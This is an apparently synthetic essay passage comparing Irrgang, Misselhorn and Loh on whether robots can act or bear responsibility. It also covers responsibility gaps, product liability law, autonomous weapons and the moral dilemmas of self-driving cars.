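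Irrgang's ban on building applies only to heavy damage, so it doesn't cover a delivery robot that scratches a parked car in some unpredictable way. But ten thousand such robots could do a great deal of minor damage, and under his condition about control, nobody could take responsibility for it.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when nobody foresaw the kind of harm. Builders can apply the rule only if they know beforehand that a technology can cause heavy damage, and Windisch observes that Irrgang seems to assume they do. Builders can foresee that a robot might injure an artery, even if they can't foresee exactly how. But if nobody had imagined the harm, neither the decision to build the robot nor anything that followed was blameworthy.

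Even when the decision was bad, it may be unclear who made it. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide describe a surgical robot that A operates, B developed and C installed, with hardware from D and an AI system from E that F trained on data from several sources. If distorted training data led to the error, none of the six is obviously responsible for it. Irrgang's "programmer" could be B, E or F, and his "collective responsibility of humans" includes all six along with everyone else.

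Ranisch and Haltaufderheide focus on the operator, whom Irrgang mostly leaves out. They argue that doctors can take on responsibility for a robot's error without having caused it, because their profession already obliges them to care for their patients. They borrow two conditions from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener: the person must be close to the event in space and time, and must play an important part in the chain of causes. The surgeon who chose the robot and is standing beside the patient meets both conditions, while a programmer, who is far away, meets only the second. A surgeon who shrugs and walks out after the accident deserves blame for that response, but not for the injury. A good surgeon would apologise, help to find out what went wrong and tell colleagues about it.

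This proposal conflicts with Irrgang's claim that people can take responsibility only for what they can control. In 2006 he wrote that machines need "parental care" like newborn babies, but he was showing how little machines could do, not explaining who answers for them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that he would accept the proposal, even though parents apologise for things their children do that they did not control. The proposal also closes only part of the responsibility gap, since Ranisch and Haltaufderheide concede that the surgeon did not control the movement and so bears no guilt for it.

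The law can compensate an injured patient without finding anyone guilty. Irrgang did not pursue this approach, but product liability is one practical way to assign the costs to those who build and sell a machine. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and requires claimants to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Member states must adapt their national law by 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Germany's Product Liability Act of 1989 contains a similar defence. The surgical robot's maker might well try to use it, and if it succeeded, the manufacturer would not have to compensate the patient, who would still have no one to blame.

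## Irrgang compared with Catrin Misselhorn and Janina Loh

Catrin Misselhorn and Janina Loh, German philosophers who have written at length on robot ethics, agree with Irrgang that today's robots cannot be morally responsible. They are more willing than he is to say that a robot can act, and they say far more about the people around the robot.

There is little sign that Misselhorn or Loh discussed Irrgang's work. Loh's survey article *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) cites 123 works, including three by Misselhorn and the article in which Sullins criticised Irrgang, but none by Irrgang himself. Misselhorn does not discuss him in *Roboterethik* (2019), a policy paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Irrgang wrote his English texts before Misselhorn's main book and Loh's articles on the subject. If he answered them anywhere, it was probably in his 2020 book.

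The one clear link is Windisch's Vienna thesis on Irrgang and Sullins. Windisch became interested in the topic in Loh's seminar on robot ethics and thanks Loh, the co-supervisor, for doing most of the supervision. So Loh very probably knew Irrgang's argument by 2019, at least through a student's account. The three do not seem to have replied to one another, so one can compare only their positions.

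Loh published articles on robots from 2017 to 2019 under the name Janina Loh. *About Toni Loh*, from the philosophy festival phil.cologne, uses Loh's current name and gives Loh's pronouns as none, they/them or neopronouns. Loh has been a professor of applied ethics at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University since October 2024.

### Misselhorn on machines that decide

Misselhorn gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that comes across a ladybird. Whether to drive round the insect or kill it to clean the floor is a small moral question. Ordinary models cannot take this into account, but one prototype spares insects and has an optional "kill button" for spiders. A care robot faces harder questions, such as how insistently to remind someone to take their medicine, or when to call the family of a person who has not moved for a while. It has to weigh the person's self-determination against their health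 and their relatives' worry.

Irrgang would say that the programmer makes these decisions. Misselhorn considers this objection and replies that programmers can predict less and less of what their systems will do. Her example is AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of the board game Go and found its strategies by playing against itself, so its makers did not choose its moves.

Misselhorn sets two conditions for agency, according to Loh's 2017 survey, also called *Roboterethik*. An agent must originate its own behaviour and act for reasons. The first condition allows the behaviour to be determined, as long as its causes lie inside the agent and are to some extent under its control. Whether the agent got its reasons from upbringing or from programming is secondary. Irrgang differs from Misselhorn here, because he takes a goal fixed by somebody else to be the mark of a mere action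 scheme.

In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (2018), quoted in English in Noller's *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* (2022), Misselhorn writes of machines that make moral decisions and act on them "in a functional sense". Roughly, something in the machine serves the function that weighing reasons serves in a person, but she does not think that machines act as people do. Noller places her between those who see AI as a mere tool and those who expect it to reproduce consciousness and free will.

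A machine can therefore be a morally relevant agent in a limited sense and still bear no responsibility. Misselhorn sets four conditions for being responsible for an action:

- **Free will.** The action rests on the agent's free will.
- **Causality.** It would not have come about without the agent.
- **Intention.** The agent meant to do it, or at least accepted its consequences.
- **Knowledge.** The agent knew the consequences, could have foreseen them, or could have found out with reasonable effort.

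In her summary she says that machines meet none of the four conditions. That cannot be quite right, because a robot that knocks someone over meets the causal condition as she defines it. In the body of the paper she makes a more careful claim, which is enough for her conclusion. She says there that machines do not meet every condition, since they have no free will and ascribing intention and knowledge to them is problematic.

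### Why she keeps life and death from machines

Misselhorn thinks responsibility gaps are real, and she takes her main case from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In it, a military robot kills people in breach of the laws of war. Nobody programmed it to do so, could have foreseen the killings, or could control the robot once the operation had begun. Sparrow concludes that using such robots is immoral.

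Misselhorn doubts that a person can close the responsibility gap by supervising the machine and perhaps pressing a button to accept responsibility before it starts. People may not be able to stay attentive for hours and then intervene within seconds. They also depend on the machine for information and know that it has passed many quality checks, so they have reason to trust it over their own doubts. And it seems unfair to make users bear all the responsibility when the programmers' algorithms largely determine what happens. She thinks a gap can arise even when a human makes every decision, presumably because that human still relies on information from the system.

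If Misselhorn is right, the supervisor of a weapon may have too little real control to be responsible for what it does. This is a problem for Irrgang's controllability rule, which forbids people to build dangerous technology that they cannot control, because a supervised weapon looks controllable in theory.

Her argument against letting machines kill does not depend on the gap. She says that people have no moral duty to kill in war, only a permission that suspends the general ban on killing in a particular situation. She concludes that a human being should always make the decision to kill a particular person. This needs a further step, because people can often delegate what they are merely permitted to do. The missing step may be that a permission leaves open whether to use it, and that only someone who can understand what it means to kill should decide. Irrgang could easily have supplied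 this step, since he thinks there is nobody in a robot to understand anything.

Misselhorn extends the argument to self-driving cars. To reduce the harm from unavoidable accidents, programmers would need a cost function, a formula that ranks the possible outcomes and so determines who gets hurt. She compares using such a formula to choosing targets for a weapon. Using it presupposes a duty to injure or kill innocent people to prevent something worse, which is hard to reconcile with German law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that shooting down a hijacked airliner violates the human dignity of its passengers.

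Some of Misselhorn's opponents reply that killing innocent people could remain wrong even if there were a duty to minimize deaths. She answers that the victims would keep their right to defend themselves, so one person would have a moral duty to do what another had a moral right to prevent. She doubts that moral duties can work like that.

She accepts some moral rules in a car, such as putting human life before property and animals. She also welcomes care robots that adapt to whether their users worry more about privacy or about health risks, provided the users have freely chosen them and can make basic decisions about their lives. Her guidelines for robot ethics are that machines should promote self-determination, that they should not decide over life and death, and that humans must always keep control and take responsibility. The demand for constant control is hard to reconcile with her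 own doubts about supervision and, taken strictly, would rule out many of the machines she wants to allow.

### Loh's responsibility relation

Irrgang says who is responsible and for what. Loh (2017), in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, argues that a full statement of responsibility has five elements, and illustrates them with a theft:

| Element | Question | In the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who is responsible? | The thief |
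| Object | For what? | The theft |
| Authority | Before whom? | The court |
| Addressee | Towards whom? | The person robbed |
| Normative criteria | By which norms? | Criminal law |

The addressee is the one affected, and the reason anyone speaks of responsibility at all. Irrgang states that the programmer is responsible for the consequences of a robot's action, which makes the programmer the subject and the consequences the object. Windisch objects that Irrgang does not say whom people would have to answer to, so the missing element is the authority.

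Loh says that a subject of responsibility needs three groups of capacities. The first is the ability to communicate, since being responsible means being able to give an answer. The second is autonomy, which covers knowing the consequences, understanding the context, being a person who persists through time, and having some influence on events. The third is judgement, including reflection and the ability to make and keep promises. Misselhorn makes free will a separate condition, whereas Loh treats it at most as a presupposition of autonomy.

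All these capacities come in degrees, so responsibility does too. To rank machines, Loh draws on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who ask in *Moral Machines* (2009) how far a machine functions *as if* it had the relevant abilities. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh compares calling the robot face Kismet responsible with calling an infant or an animal responsible. Another robot, Cog, learned by trial and error that a toy car rolls only when pushed from the front or back. Loh compares Cog with a very young child, but neither comparison makes the robot responsible in the ordinary sense.

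Loh ties the higher rank to learning, and ties learning to "non-determined" algorithms, which can give different outputs for the same input. The second link is doubtful, because a learning program still learns when a programmer fixes its random numbers so that it gives the same result every time. There are also non-determined programs that don't learn, such as one that simulates a coin toss.

Kismet and Cog are also old machines. Language models communicate far better than either, and they do much of what Loh counts as judgement, at least functionally. This is a reason to rank them higher on Loh's scale, but not yet to call them responsible, because Loh doubts that machines will soon be able to set their own ultimate ends or examine their own moral principles. On Irrgang's view, such progress is irrelevant because it does not show that a machine has a first-person perspective.

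### The responsibility network on the road

Loh takes the term "responsibility network" from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser and uses it for cases where people feel sure that someone is responsible but cannot say who. The parties in such a network bear responsibility to the extent that they have the capacities for it. They also play different roles, so one party may be the subject of one responsibility and the authority for another.

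Loh's main example is road traffic with automated cars. In the law journal InTeR (2018), Loh includes in this network the person in the driver's seat, even if the car is driving itself, as well as owners, sellers, programmers, designers, lawyers, driving instructors, other road users and the public. Because nobody can answer for road traffic as a whole, Loh divides it into smaller objects, such as the safety of road users or preparing people for the moral problems of driving, each with its own subjects, authorities and norms.

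German civil law already does something similar, as Loh notes, crediting a colleague. Someone injured by an automated car can first claim damages from its keeper. The keeper may be able to recover the money from the car's manufacturer, and the manufacturer from the company that made the software, so each is responsible to a different party and for something different.

The car cannot be a subject in the network, because some humans are always better qualified. It can be an object, for instance of the owner's responsibility to keep it roadworthy. Loh thinks it might even be an addressee, a role that requires no capacities. In the 2017 survey, however, Loh writes that the car is responsible for the standard driving parameters and the driver for the moral decisions. Two pages later Loh denies that the car can be a subject, so this is probably loose wording, of the kind Irrgang used about computers.

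The same survey contains a more specific proposal, about a case in which children run in front of an automated car that cannot stop in time. The car can brake and probably hit them, steer into oncoming traffic, or go through a railing and down a slope, which would kill the driver. Loh thinks the manufacturer should not build in a standard reaction, because nobody has found an answer that satisfies all our moral intuitions and a standard one would restrict the driver's autonomy. Drivers should instead record their moral convictions beforehand, perhaps in a questionnaire, and the car should apply them. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the car working properly, and the driver for its moral choices.

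Misselhorn's arguments count heavily against this proposal. A questionnaire that determines whom the car hits is a cost function written by the driver, and it seems no better to let drivers choose targets than to let programmers do so. Filling it in also resembles pressing a button to accept responsibility. Loh could reply that drivers who have thought about the question in advance have more real control than a supervisor with half a second to react. That is a fair answer about control, but it doesn't show that anyone may make such a choice about strangers. The proposal also doesn't cover driverless taxis, whose passengers aren't drivers in any ordinary sense.

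### Where the three disagree

| | Irrgang | Misselhorn | Loh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a machine act? | Only in an abstract sense, without an acting subject | Yes, in a limited, functional sense | Weakly, and by degrees |
| Can it be responsible? | No | No | Not yet |
| Is there a responsibility gap? | He does not discuss it, but his premises allow one | Yes, sometimes even under human supervision | The network is meant to prevent one |
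| What should people do? | Build nothing uncontrollable that can do heavy damage | Keep life-and-death decisions and control in human hands | Spell out each party's responsibilities |

Misselhorn could object that Irrgang has no good way to describe a care robot that learns its user's habits and stops reminding her about a pill she always refuses. No programmer chose this, yet we can ask whether the robot gave enough weight to her health. Irrgang could reply that he too lets people judge what a robot does, and that they can do so without supposing that anyone inside it did the weighing. To that extent, they disagree only about a word. But Misselhorn can tell an engineer which values the robot should balance and whose standards it should follow, while Irrgang offers the engineer very little guidance.

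Irrgang could object in turn that Misselhorn's wording wrongly treats the machine as the one that decides. If machines decide nothing, a rule that they must not decide over life and death forbids nothing. The rule would have to forbid *people* to set up machines that kill without a human choosing the victim. This wording is better because it identifies who would break the rule. Misselhorn could adopt it and still hold that a machine which weighs values differs from an automatic loom in morally important ways.

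Irrgang could object to Loh that a network which includes driving instructors and the general public makes everyone responsible for something but nobody responsible for the injury. For ordinary cases, Loh can answer by asking who was responsible for the brakes, the software or the warning. Loh also insists that responsibility needs a subject, and rejects theories that assign it to "the system".

Misselhorn can take this objection further. Loh assigns people responsibility according to their capacities, including knowing the consequences and having influence on them. If nobody could foresee or prevent a car's sudden swerve, nobody had these capacities with regard to it, and the responsibility gap returns. Loh says that designers and users bear responsibility when the machine cannot. But this follows only if someone must be responsible, and Sparrow's case puts that in doubt.

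Loh's best reply relies on distinguishing responsibility for what has happened from responsibility for what is still to be done. A network can define in advance who must test the car, watch for faults and help the injured. It would not make anyone guilty of the swerve, but fewer people could say that the matter was none of their business. The most plausible reading of Irrgang's rule also moves responsibility back to earlier decisions, though he names fewer of the people who make them.

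Loh also argues, against both Misselhorn and Irrgang, that we assume but cannot prove that humans have free will or similar abilities, so it is risky to exclude other beings for lacking them. Misselhorn could respond by giving up free will as a condition and relying on intention and knowledge. Irrgang already accepts that we only attribute mental states to others, and thinks we have good reasons to attribute human ones only to humans. Both could add that the objection also applies to Loh, who denies the car the role of subject because it lacks certain capacities.

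Loh seems aware of this and is interested in theories in which responsibility arises between beings rather than belonging to any one of them. Allan Hanson, for example, describes two people who want to kill someone. One of them chases the victim into the road, where a car runs the victim over. Hanson holds that the two people and the car together are responsible for the murder, though the car is not responsible by itself. He adds that such a group must include a human being, because only humans supply the will behind an intention. Loh criticises this requirement for falling back on an individual capacity, whereas Irrgang would have thought it the only part of the theory that Hanson got right.
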